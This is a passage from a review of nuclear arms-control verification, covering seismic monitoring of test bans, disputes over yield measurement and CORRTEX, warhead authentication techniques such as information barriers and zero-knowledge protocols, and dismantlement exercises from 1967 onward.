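The network also helped seismologists find a better test for explosions. First motion had proved unreliable, because background noise often hides whether the trace starts up or down. The new method compared body waves, which include the P-wave and travel through the Earth's interior, with surface waves, which travel along the surface. An underground explosion is a sudden push from a small space, so it produces much weaker surface waves than a slipping fault does.

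Seismologists can distinguish earthquakes from explosions by comparing two magnitudes, one calculated from body waves (*mb*) and the other from surface waves (*Ms*). In Nevada, earthquakes had an *Ms* about 0.8 units higher than explosions with the same *mb*. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so the earthquakes' surface waves were more than six times as large. In a later study of events of magnitude 4.5 and above, 90 percent could be identified as earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out at sea to be tests. The rest could be classified by comparing *Ms* with *mb*. But the first results from this method appeared around 1963, too late to help the negotiators.

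### Three inspections or seven

Vela's research changed the American position on inspections before 1963. In 1960 the United States wanted to inspect about 30 percent of unidentified events, which it estimated would mean 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The estimate of 20 relied on Soviet earthquake numbers extrapolated from the records of 1932 and 1936. Better data cut the estimated number of shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and Vela's researchers expected 10 to 15 of those to remain unidentified. In August 1962 American and British negotiators said they would accept fewer than 12 to 20 inspections. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, the United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten, and early in 1963 to seven.

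Soviet negotiators had said since 1959 that the number of inspections should be a political choice, and they did not base their offers on any such calculation. They offered three inspections in 1961, none for most of 1962, and two or three again after the Cuban missile crisis. The two governments also argued over sealed automatic seismic stations, which three American and three Soviet scientists had proposed at a conference in London. The Americans wanted at least seven stations on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept three, the same numbers as in the dispute over inspections.

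Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and by the spring of 1963 a comprehensive ban lacked the votes even with an inspection quota that the Soviet Union could accept. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would sign a treaty that left out underground tests. An American delegation then tried once more for a full ban in Moscow. It asked for its only seismologist, Frank Press, to meet his Soviet counterparts, but the hosts said those scientists were all away or unavailable. Within days the negotiators turned to the partial ban, which covered only places that each side could monitor with its own instruments. Its text doesn't mention verification.

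Richards and Zavales think the general belief that seismology was inadequate did much to prevent a full ban in 1963. That explanation no longer holds by the late 1960s, when seismologists could do what the United States had wanted in 1963, even without the network that the 1958 conference had recommended. Governments still carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the talks failed.

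The research continued because the American government wanted to know about Soviet weapons even when it had no treaty to check and was not negotiating one, and because the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made better monitoring one of their conditions for supporting the partial ban. The Seismological Society of America plausibly credits Vela and its successors with the technical basis for all American test-ban negotiations.

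### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, so inspectors had to measure an explosion's size as well as identify it. Seismologists had little influence on the choice of limit. The American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100, and the Secretary of Defense insisted on 150. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that stations outside the testing country could readily have monitored any of these limits.

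To estimate a yield, seismologists average the magnitudes from many stations and convert the result with a formula based on explosions of known size. The formula differs from site to site. Richards and Zavales give these for the two main test sites, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1. The Nevada formula would give its yield as roughly 470 kilotons, because it corrects for the hot rock beneath Nevada, which absorbs more of the seismic waves. American officials had known of such differences since the 1960s. In 1977 a scientific panel at the Air Force's monitoring centre agreed that Soviet readings needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981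 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, all the Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected from lawful tests.

Officials also misdescribed the remaining error. Remote seismic measurements in 1974 were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning 95 percent of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300. But a country that cheated could not control the direction of the error, and a 300-kiloton test had only one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less. Two such tests had one chance in 1,600 of both doing so.

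The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic measurement with an American technique called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how quickly it shortens. The speed of the shock wave, together with the properties of the rock, gives the yield. The administration called this a direct measurement. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, rejects the distinction, since both methods infer the yield from a signal that has passed through rock. Their error ranges were also closer than the political argument suggested:

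| Method | Error factor at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| Seismic, P-waves only, from outside the country (1974) | 2 |
| Best seismic methods from outside the country (1988) | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| The same after calibrating the test site | 1.3 |
| CORRTEX, by the administration's estimate | 1.3 |

A later study for the American arms control agency supports the figure for CORRTEX. In *Yield Determination Uncertainties Using the Strong-Shock Algorithim*, Pound and Kent (1990) used data from forty explosions to estimate its error at roughly 26 percent for yields above 40 kilotons. But CORRTEX was sensitive to the layout. For a test near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

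In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try the rival methods on two real explosions, one at each side's test site, in the Joint Verification Experiment. The United States hoped the experiment would give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX, according to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). American aircraft carried 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment to the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and the Soviet hosts let the Americans drill with their own rig. The Nevada explosion alone cost $25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set*. In the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), Wade recalls tension among the American workers and intelligence agents in both delegations.

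The Nevada test took place on 17 August 1988. CORRTEX measured its yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations measured 140, the yield the Soviet news agency said the Americans had planned. The State Department said the test had complied. CORRTEX may still have worked as expected, since its error factor of 1.3 meant that a 140-kiloton explosion could read anywhere from about 108 to 182. But the readings showed that the method Washington favoured could also make a lawful test look like a violation.

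Seismic and on-site yield estimates agreed well for the Soviet test on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined two seismic estimates to get 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, got 118 kilotons from recordings at four stations within 750 km.

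The American side made its own measurement of an explosion at the Soviet site, which it could use to calibrate seismic readings there. The Soviet Union also gave the Americans the yields of five past tests. Soviet scientists saw CORRTEX at work and could compare its readings with their own. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had never worked together before. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* records that Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists.

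In 1990, the Threshold Treaty and its companion on peaceful nuclear explosions received new verification protocols. Each side could inspect the site of the other's weapon tests if the planned yield was above 35 kilotons, and could use both seismic and on-site yield measurements if it was above 50 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with the ratification of the Threshold Treaty that December.

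Van der Vink and Paine consider the dispute largely spurious. CORRTEX works only if the host announces a test and lets the inspector drill beside it, so it cannot detect secret tests. They argue that officials who opposed a complete ban promoted CORRTEX partly for that reason, and cite a former Pentagon official who wrote that some colleagues regarded its limitations as virtues. Both authors were involved in seismic monitoring. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site in 1986, and van der Vink worked for a university consortium that installed more. But Lamb also found CORRTEX irrelevant to a complete ban, and in 1988 the U.S. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that it would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic methods.

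The experiment helped the two governments finish a stalled treaty, but by then Gorbachev's rise had improved relations and both had already decided to settle the matter. The treaty changed little, because both sides said they had kept to its limit since 1976.

### From the Group of Scientific Experts to a worldwide network

In 1976, at Sweden's initiative, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international exchange of seismic data. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. They had no mandate to negotiate a treaty or to decide whether their system was good enough to verify one, so they could keep working when talks on a full ban stopped in 1980.

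The group tried out its design three times. In 1984 national stations measured the times and sizes of seismic signals and sent the figures over the network meteorologists use for weather data. In 1991 stations also sent complete digital recordings, and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed them. The third test began in January 1995 with a single prototype international data centre near Washington. ARPA had developed it from its own seismic research centre, spending most of its remaining seismic budget since 1991 on the work.

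The 1994 plan for this third test called for about 20 arrays, which are groups of linked seismometers, and 30 single stations. The designers expected this network to detect events down to magnitude 3 to 3.5 across much of Eurasia and North America. That was significantly better than experts in 1960 had expected of the much denser network from the Geneva conference.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty kept the main features of the design. It provides for 50 primary seismic stations that send data continuously, 120 auxiliary stations that send it on request, and an international data centre, now in Vienna. Negotiators added sensors for underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

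The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the clearest case of a treaty adopting a system that researchers had already built. In 1958 experts had agreed on a network that did not yet exist, and every new measurement gave one side or the other a reason to reopen the agreement. The negotiators of 1994 to 1996 could examine data from a working network. That probably saved them years, although it was not why the negotiations began. The Soviet Union had stopped testing for 19 months from 1985 and offered to make this permanent if the United States also stopped, but the Reagan administration declined. The Soviet Union suspended its tests again in 1991, and France did so in 1992. In September 1992 the American Congress imposed a moratorium and banned American tests after 1996, unless another country tested after that date. Formal negotiations began in January 1994.

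The treaty has still not entered into force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States, Russia and China, according to Wikipedia's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small or well-hidden tests. Seismologists can lower the size below which tests escape identification, but not to zero.

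The sensors already work, and they detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. On-site inspections, however, cannot take place until the treaty is in force.

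## How to confirm a warhead without revealing its design

An inspector who wants to know whether a sealed container holds a warhead has to bring an instrument within a few metres of it, whereas seismologists can check a test ban from thousands of kilometres away. Weapons laboratories have worked on such instruments since the 1980s, and universities later joined them. They found it fairly easy to recognise plutonium, but much harder to give the inspector a credible answer while hiding the measurement behind it.

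### What the radiation reveals

The plutonium in a weapon is mostly plutonium-239, mixed with a few percent of plutonium-240. These isotopes (forms of the same element) emit gamma rays at different energies, so a detector that sorts gamma rays by energy can show which isotopes are present and in what proportion. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, favour gamma rays of about 640 kiloelectronvolts (keV), because ordinary storage containers do little to block them. About 5 mm of lead is needed to absorb half of the gamma rays near that energy, compared with only 0.3 mm at 150 keV.

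Gamma rays are unreliable for estimating the mass of plutonium because the plutonium absorbs most of them before they reach its surface. An instrument from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, estimated that a solid ball contained at least 290 grams of plutonium, when it contained 2,230 grams.

Neutrons escape more easily. Plutonium-240 atoms split spontaneously, usually releasing two or three neutrons each time, and a gram emits about 1,000 neutrons a second. A simple count doesn't give the mass, because some of these neutrons split other atoms, and plutonium oxide produces extra neutrons. Physicists therefore record how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes. From these three rates they can calculate the rate of spontaneous splitting, the amount of further splitting and the contribution from oxide. The rate of spontaneous splitting gives the mass of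 plutonium-240, and the isotope ratio from the gamma rays then gives the total mass of plutonium.

Highly enriched uranium emits too few neutrons for this method, and its main gamma ray, at 186 keV, is easy to block. Inspectors would have to fire neutrons into the object and count the atoms that split in response. In 2014, Göttsche and Kirchner judged that reliable techniques for uranium were at an early stage.

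The raw data have to stay secret because someone could use them to reverse engineer the weapon, as Kütt and Glaser warn in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019).

### Attribute measurement

For an attribute measurement, host and inspector have to agree on a threshold for each property. In 2000, American laboratories showed Russian officials a system that tested six properties of plutonium:

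| Property | What the system tested |
|---|---|
| Presence | Whether plutonium's characteristic gamma rays stood out clearly from the background |
| Isotope ratio | Whether there was less than 0.1 gram of plutonium-240 for each gram of plutonium-239 |
| Mass | Whether there was more than 500 grams of plutonium |
| Age | Whether the plutonium dated from before or after 1 January 1997 |
| Absence of oxide | Whether gamma rays and neutrons together indicated oxide instead of metal |
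| Symmetry | Whether the neutron count in any of eight groups of detectors differed from the average by more than 15 percent |

The designers could use 500 grams because the United States had already disclosed that all its plutonium pits, the cores of its weapons, contain at least that much. A later Russian device used the same isotope ratio but required more than 2 kg, according to Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*.

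A low threshold protects the secret but lets a host cheat with less plutonium. The United States has said that, hypothetically, 4 kg of plutonium is enough for one nuclear explosive. A host could cast that amount into seven metal pieces, and each would pass a 500-gram test. If the plutonium came from a real weapon, the pieces would also have the right isotope ratio and age. A host might also cover unsuitable plutonium with several millimetres of weapon-grade metal, since gamma rays mainly show the composition of the surface.

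Raising the threshold would make these tricks harder, but it would also bring the published figure closer to the secret one. A genuine warhead might then fail because material around the plutonium absorbed part of the signal. Göttsche and Kirchner therefore want methods that shielding affects less, which would let negotiators set thresholds closer to the true values.

Another approach is to test for more properties. A warhead contains high explosive next to its plutonium, and dismantlement separates the two. *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* (Chichester, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) used neutrons that the plutonium emits to look for the explosive. Hydrogen and nitrogen in the explosive absorb some of these neutrons and emit gamma rays of known energies.

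The researchers tested the idea at Idaho National Laboratory with a plutonium disk, extra neutron sources and shells of mock explosive. One detector needed three to five hours to confirm about 5.4 kg of the mock material, and they calculated that four detectors would need about an hour. But 2 kg of one mixture gave no measurable nitrogen signal after almost 15 hours. Because the mock explosive gives the same signal as real explosive, the method cannot prove that explosive is present, and it is better at showing that dismantlement has removed it.

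### Template measurement

With a template, the two sides agree on a reference warhead and store its signature, so they don't need to agree on what a warhead contains. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, point out that the signature in Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) is only 16 numbers, each a count of gamma rays in one energy band. A cheap detector can collect enough gamma rays in minutes, whereas attribute measurements may take hours.

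Yan and Glaser report a general view that templates are harder to cheat than attributes. The seven pieces of plutonium in the example above would all fail to match the signature of a complete weapon. A template also identifies the type of warhead, but each new type needs its own reference. For a mixed collection of weapons, a list of common attributes may be more practical.

The comparison works only if the reference object is a real warhead. If the host supplies a dummy instead, every copy of that dummy will pass. The usual proposal is to let the inspector choose the reference warhead at random from the missiles on duty. A state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies, and it cannot know in advance which missile the inspector will choose. The two sides then need seals and surveillance to show that the same warhead reaches the measuring room.

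They also have to protect the template afterwards. The inspector cannot keep it because it contains secrets, and the host cannot keep it alone because the host could swap in another. Attribute measurements could provide some evidence that the reference is real, but they would not solve this custody problem.

### Information barriers and who can trust them

Both methods normally need an information barrier between the secret measurement and the inspector. Kütt and Glaser built a simple one around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. It uses a template and works as follows:

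1. A crystal flashes when a gamma ray hits it, and a light sensor turns the flash into an electrical pulse. A higher pulse means a more energetic gamma ray.
2. A circuit card measures the pulse and assigns it to one of 256 energy channels.
3. The computer counts the pulses in each channel. Welding rods containing thorium, wrapped around the crystal, supply a gamma ray of known energy that it uses to set the scale.
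4. After 262,144 pulses, which take two to three minutes, the computer combines the channels into twelve broad bands.
5. For each band it takes the difference between the new count and the template count, squares it and divides it by the template count. It adds the twelve results, and the object passes if the sum is below an agreed limit.

A version for inspections would show the outcome with a few small lights. The inspector has to be sure that the host cannot turn on the "pass" light with a hidden switch, and the host has to be sure that no memory chip or stray radio signal will carry the spectrum away. Either side could check by examining the device in private, but then the other would want to examine it again. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) observe in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that each side will insist on the last private inspection.

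In one solution, the two sides design the measuring device together and share as much of the building and testing as they can. The host then certifies several copies. The inspector randomly picks one copy to use on the warhead and at least one other to take home and dismantle. The copy that measures the warhead never has to leave the host's control.

Suppose the host has rigged five of ten copies while certifying them. The chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes home a clean one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 percent. Taking home more copies lowers the chance further if the inspector can recognise a rigged device by examining it.

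Random selection needs an unbroken chain of custody for the chosen copies and a final test inside the host's facility. That test is awkward because a realistic test source contains kilograms of plutonium and belongs to the host. MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory doubted that anyone yet understood well how to carry out random selection in practice.

The United Kingdom and Norway began trying joint design in 2007. Their device checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above a threshold. Their report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), describes tests at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 on plutonium samples of several hundred grams. The team wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in code much closer to machine instructions, to learn which was easier to authenticate. But the two governments called the device a research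 tool and said it would be hard to use in a real inspection.

Simpler hardware should leave fewer places to hide a switch. The American system of 2000 used five computers, and a successor ran Windows XP. The Apple IIe's processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have mapped its entire circuit from photographs. It also seems implausible that its designers in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat a warhead inspection nobody had yet imagined.

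An old processor solves only part of the problem, because Kütt and Glaser had to add two new circuit cards that both sides would also need to trust. They also tested the device with small laboratory sources instead of plutonium. Chichester and colleagues used analogue circuits instead of digital processing in their barrier. These circuits discard gamma rays outside a few chosen energy ranges, and the operator removes the cable that carries the full spectrum before measuring a warhead. Some unwanted signals still got through near the edges of those ranges, but the team thinks better tuning would reduce them.

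Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that, after almost thirty years of research, no information barrier had satisfied host and inspector at once.

### Zero-knowledge measurement

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the warhead's secret design. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) adapts zero-knowledge proofs from cryptography to compare a test object with a reference warhead.

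A beam of fast neutrons passes through the object to an array of detectors behind it. Dense parts let fewer neutrons through, so the counts would normally form an image of the weapon's interior. To prevent this, the host preloads the detectors with the negative of that image. The fewer neutrons a genuine warhead would let through to a detector, the higher the starting count the host gives it. If the object is genuine, every detector ends with the same expected total.

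In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston chose detectors with no electronics. Each is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets of overheated liquid. A fast neutron that interacts with a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubble stays in place until someone counts it, so the host can load a detector with bubbles beforehand by exposing it to neutrons.

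Suppose the genuine warhead gives 3,000 counts at one position. The host preloads that detector with 2,000, so the total should be 5,000. Neutron counts vary randomly by about the square root of their average, or about 71 counts here. A fake that lets through enough neutrons for 3,400 counts would bring the total to 5,400. The extra 400 counts are 5.7 times the normal variation, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

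The preload must also be random, with an average of 2,000 bubbles. If the host preloaded exactly 2,000 every time, only the 3,000 counts from the warhead would vary, and the standard deviation of the totals would be 55 instead of 71. After enough repetitions, an inspector could use that difference to work out the secret number. When both parts vary randomly, their variances add up to 5,000 however the host divides the total, so the inspector can't learn the number from the spread either.

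The host could still try to cheat by preloading the fake's detector with 1,600 counts, so that the 3,400 counts from the fake bring it to the expected 5,000. The host must therefore offer two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the test object and which behind the genuine reference. If the doctored detector goes behind the reference, it ends at 4,600 instead of 5,000. A cheating host has a 50 percent chance of going undetected in one round, but only a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected in five.

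An honest host reveals nothing, but a host that presents a fake risks exposing part of the secret image, which the designers count as a further deterrent. This exposure could also hurt an honest host whose warheads differ slightly from manufacturing. To address this, the designers shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so the inspector may learn that a difference exists but not where it is.

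Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the principle in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, using seven detectors and a pattern of aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. They made ten exposures of each pattern, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. The results were consistent with chance for the matching pattern but not for any of the three fakes, which they made by swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one.

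A fourth fake, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was harder to detect. A genuine object would produce a difference at least as large as this fake's about 1.3 percent of the time, so Philippe and colleagues suggested a stricter test or more repetitions. They used no nuclear material and measured the objects from only one angle and at one neutron energy.

They also calculated the odds that a host escapes detection when it presents nine fakes and one genuine reference, with nine preloads doctored to match the fakes and one correct preload. The correct preload has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the reference. If it goes to a fake instead, the host escapes only if the measurement misses the mismatch. Assuming that happens 10 percent of the time, the host's total chance of escaping in a single round is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent.

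High-energy neutrons show shape and density well but do not distinguish well between isotopes of uranium, so a host might replace weapon-grade uranium with a less useful kind undetected. To detect such a swap, the Princeton group proposed adding detectors to the side and a second beam of lower energy. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead used resonances, the energies at which each isotope absorbs neutrons especially strongly.

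In the MIT approach, the host adds a filter of secret composition, and the inspector records only the combined signal of filter and object, then compares it with the one from the reference. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) found in simulations that the method could catch fakes without revealing the weapon's isotopes or geometry. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) then showed experimentally that the method was feasible. The combined signal may still reveal an upper limit on how much of an isotope the object contains, since the object cannot contain more of it than the object and filter together.

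Like the Princeton method, the MIT method requires a genuine reference. Sandia National Laboratories (2015) reviewed the Princeton proposal and found that it made guarding the reference between inspections considerably harder. The reviewers still thought that choosing preloads and equipment at the last minute could be valuable, and that the bubble detectors could be useful for ordinary templates. Mayhew and colleagues add two practical obstacles. Zero-knowledge systems are complex, and few government negotiators are familiar with them.

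### What researchers have shown on real weapons

Template systems have the longest record with real weapons. Since 1994, a predecessor of TRIS has checked the identity of plutonium pits in containers at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. In later tests there, TRIS reliably identified several types of complete weapons and components. Another American system, which fires neutrons at an object and analyses the response, correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components in a blind test. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the system can detect a change of about 4 percent in the amount of fissile material. But Yan and Glaser note that nobody appeared to have combined it with an information barrier.

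The best evidence for the attribute approach is the American demonstration of 2000. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* reports that on 16 August, as Russian officials watched at Los Alamos, the system confirmed that a real weapon pit had the declared characteristics and released no classified information. The Russian device with the 2 kg threshold was demonstrated in 2009 on several kilograms of reference plutonium.

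These results answer many of the physics questions, at least for plutonium. They are weaker evidence that inspectors from another country could trust the measurements, because the Americans were using their own equipment on their own weapons. The Russian visitors in 2000 could watch the system work and examine it afterwards, but they had not built it. The Princeton method would require less trust in electronics, but its 2016 test used only metal cubes.

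*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype, tested in a computer simulation, that uses zero-knowledge proofs to track warheads between measurements without disclosing sensitive operational data. Such a system could help inspectors check a host's records over time, but they would still need a physical measurement to know that the object in the container was a warhead.

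## Dismantlement exercises since 1967 and why no treaty has used them

Besides measuring a sealed container, inspectors have to get inside a weapons plant and keep track of a warhead while technicians take it apart behind closed doors. Governments have rehearsed this work several times since 1967, once with dozens of real weapons, but no treaty has yet called for it.

### Field Test 34

In the 1960s the United States offered to move 60,000 kg of weapon-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union would move 40,000 kg, with both sides getting the material by destroying weapons. To find out whether a country could show this destruction to inspectors, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Defense Department paid for a trial called Field Test 34 (FT-34). It ran from 21 June to 20 October 1967 at four American plants and took about 43 person-years, according to the agency's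 *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969).

Military officers played the inspectors, in teams of two or four. They examined 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes. One type of fake was a practice bomb with a ball of plutonium inside. The most sophisticated was a mock warhead in the body of a Hawk anti-aircraft missile, which the designers expected to pass every check. Teams worked at four levels of access, each adding to the one before:

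| What inspectors could use | Real weapons they called real | Fakes they called fake | Classified facts exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon's exterior, size and weight | 85% | 3% | 34 |
| Open access doors and a Geiger counter | 90% | 40% | 41 |
| A neutron counter and a gamma-ray detector | 92% | 53% | 60 |
| X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 112 |

The inspectors had to call an object real unless they could give a reason for doubt, which partly explains why they rejected so few fakes on appearance. But even with X-rays they accepted more than a third of the fakes. Every team got every object right only in a later paper exercise, which assumed inspectors had complete access to the disassembly.

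Some of the secrets leaked from things nobody had tried to hide. Inspectors could work out the dimensions of a weapon's core from an empty shipping container, and the frequency of the weapon's radar from the length of an antenna on the casing. One team collected a tiny radioactive sample from a work area, and analysis of it revealed another classified fact.

Inspectors did even worse with the material removed from the weapons. They and the plants' laboratory staff carried out 504 steps of sample analysis, and the hosts cheated in 187 of them, for instance by swapping samples or altering equipment. The inspectors caught seven of these deceptions, and a final team of three professional scientists caught none. Most of the seven came to light because equipment broke down or a technician made a mistake.

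Weighing everything was not an adequate substitute. In the worst case, a team's figures for one batch of weapons were off by 800 pounds. That was only about 3 percent of the batch's weight, but about 93 percent of the weight of the fissile material that the plants recovered from a batch. Unreliable scales and copying errors contributed to the error.

The agency concluded that inspectors would need complete access to be reasonably certain that the weapons were real, but that a host wanting to protect its secrets should allow very little access, and only in a specially prepared building. The information barriers developed in later decades were an attempt to let inspectors confirm that a weapon was real without seeing secret details of its design.

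Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons plants, had doubted the value of the FT-34 test from the start. The commission's internal memo *Project Cloud Gap* (1967) explains that the government had already decided it did not matter whether the destroyed objects were real weapons, as long as the agreed amounts of material moved to peaceful uses. No such agreement followed. Aftergood's *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World* calls FT-34 "scarcely a footnote" in the history of nuclear weapons.

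### The Trilateral Initiative

By the mid-1990s the United States and Russia both had weapons material they no longer needed. The IAEA could already monitor such material in nuclear-armed states, but only under voluntary agreements that let the owner withdraw it at any time. The agency's usual measurements would also have revealed how the weapons were designed. In September 1996 the two governments and the agency began the Trilateral Initiative, which Russia had proposed, to work out a permanent monitoring arrangement that protected the design secrets. The initiative lasted six years and took nearly 200 meetings, according to Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo's *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2010).

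The parties first had to decide how much to verify. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout, describes four options in *The Trilateral Initiative*. They ranged in ambition from accepting only material that no longer had any secret properties to following warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. The parties chose to accept material in secret shapes without trying to prove that the shapes were warhead parts. The IAEA would therefore have known that weapon-grade plutonium had left military use, but not that anyone had dismantled a weapon.

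The equipment was a large box that tested three attributes of plutonium behind an information barrier: its presence, its isotope ratio and a minimum mass set for each facility. In secure mode, the box would disable itself if anyone opened it. The project never developed a method for uranium.

The parties also drafted a model agreement. Each state would decide what material to submit but could not later take it back for weapons. Monitoring would continue until the material had been consumed or was too diluted for any nuclear activity. The first sites were to be storage facilities at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. In *Verification Is Possible*, Mayhew (2021) gives an unofficial cost estimate of $10 million a year.

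Shea recalls that the two governments were about to accept the model agreement in November 2001, but that the new Bush and Putin administrations then stopped the work. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement and did not get it. A separate American-Russian deal on plutonium disposal, signed in 2000, had already drawn attention away. In 2002 the parties declared the study complete and successful and promised further talks, which never took place.

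Mayhew agrees that political will ran out first, but adds that the parties had not settled who would vouch for the equipment, who would pay, or when material counted as permanently out of military use. Cliff and colleagues describe a more basic mismatch, in which the United States wanted to submit whole plutonium pits and Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first. The working group's final report found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. That was too generous, because nobody had yet shown how the agency could trust the equipment.

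American and Russian laboratories kept developing the box without the IAEA. They demonstrated it in 2009 and were still reporting tests in 2010. The agency would have to authenticate the box independently before using it.

### The American and British exercises

The United States and the United Kingdom can test methods on real warheads together because a 1958 agreement lets them exchange nuclear weapons secrets. If a method fails to hide a secret, the other side is already allowed to see it. A joint report by the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the British (2017) describes four exercises the two countries held at weapons plants between 2002 and 2011. In the third, at Burghfield in England in 2008, an American physicist did the job of the information barrier by hand.

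The largest exercise ran from July 2010 to December 2011. The Americans played a country called Tachonia and the British played Avalonia (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). The two teams spent about 18 months negotiating an agreement, the equipment and the inspection procedures. In November 2011, Tachonian inspectors went to Burghfield to monitor the dismantlement of an Avalonian warhead, a mock-up with real fissile material and simulated explosive.

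In these exercises, dismantlement meant separating the fissile material from the explosive. Both enter the room in one container and leave in two. A detector can show fairly easily that the right container holds some plutonium. It is much harder to show that it holds *all* the plutonium and that none stayed behind. Inspectors can try looking for plutonium everywhere else, but then they have to define which places that includes and measure them.

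In 2011 the teams made that search smaller by building what they called a room within a room, a boundary around the disassembly area with cameras, seals and tamper-evident panels. They used radiation detectors to check for anything leaving.

The two governments concluded that monitoring warheads and sensitive processes is technically feasible, although no single instrument had confirmed every attribute a treaty might require. They were judging their own programme, and the inspectors came from a close ally.

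### The UK–Norway Initiative and its successors

In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began the first joint research on dismantlement between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons. They therefore could not exchange secrets as the British and Americans could. The two countries swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host, Torland, and the British playing inspectors from Luvania. The warhead was a mock gravity bomb called Odin, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

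The inspectors visited a Norwegian nuclear site in December 2008 to learn the layout and negotiate access. They returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantlement. A third, more focused exercise took place in the United Kingdom in 2010, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2012). Cliff and colleagues belonged to VERTIC, a nongovernmental organisation that observed the work.

During the 2009 visit, the inspectors checked people and equipment going in and out of rooms they could not enter, and used the information barrier four times. They reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the whole process. They were less sure that the object was an Odin bomb, because the barrier confirmed only that the expected radioactive material was present.

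Sweden and the United States then joined the United Kingdom and Norway in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, which Mayhew and colleagues date to 2015–2019. All four countries, two with nuclear weapons and two without, took part in its LETTERPRESS exercise in 2017. The partnership also continued work on managed access and information barriers.

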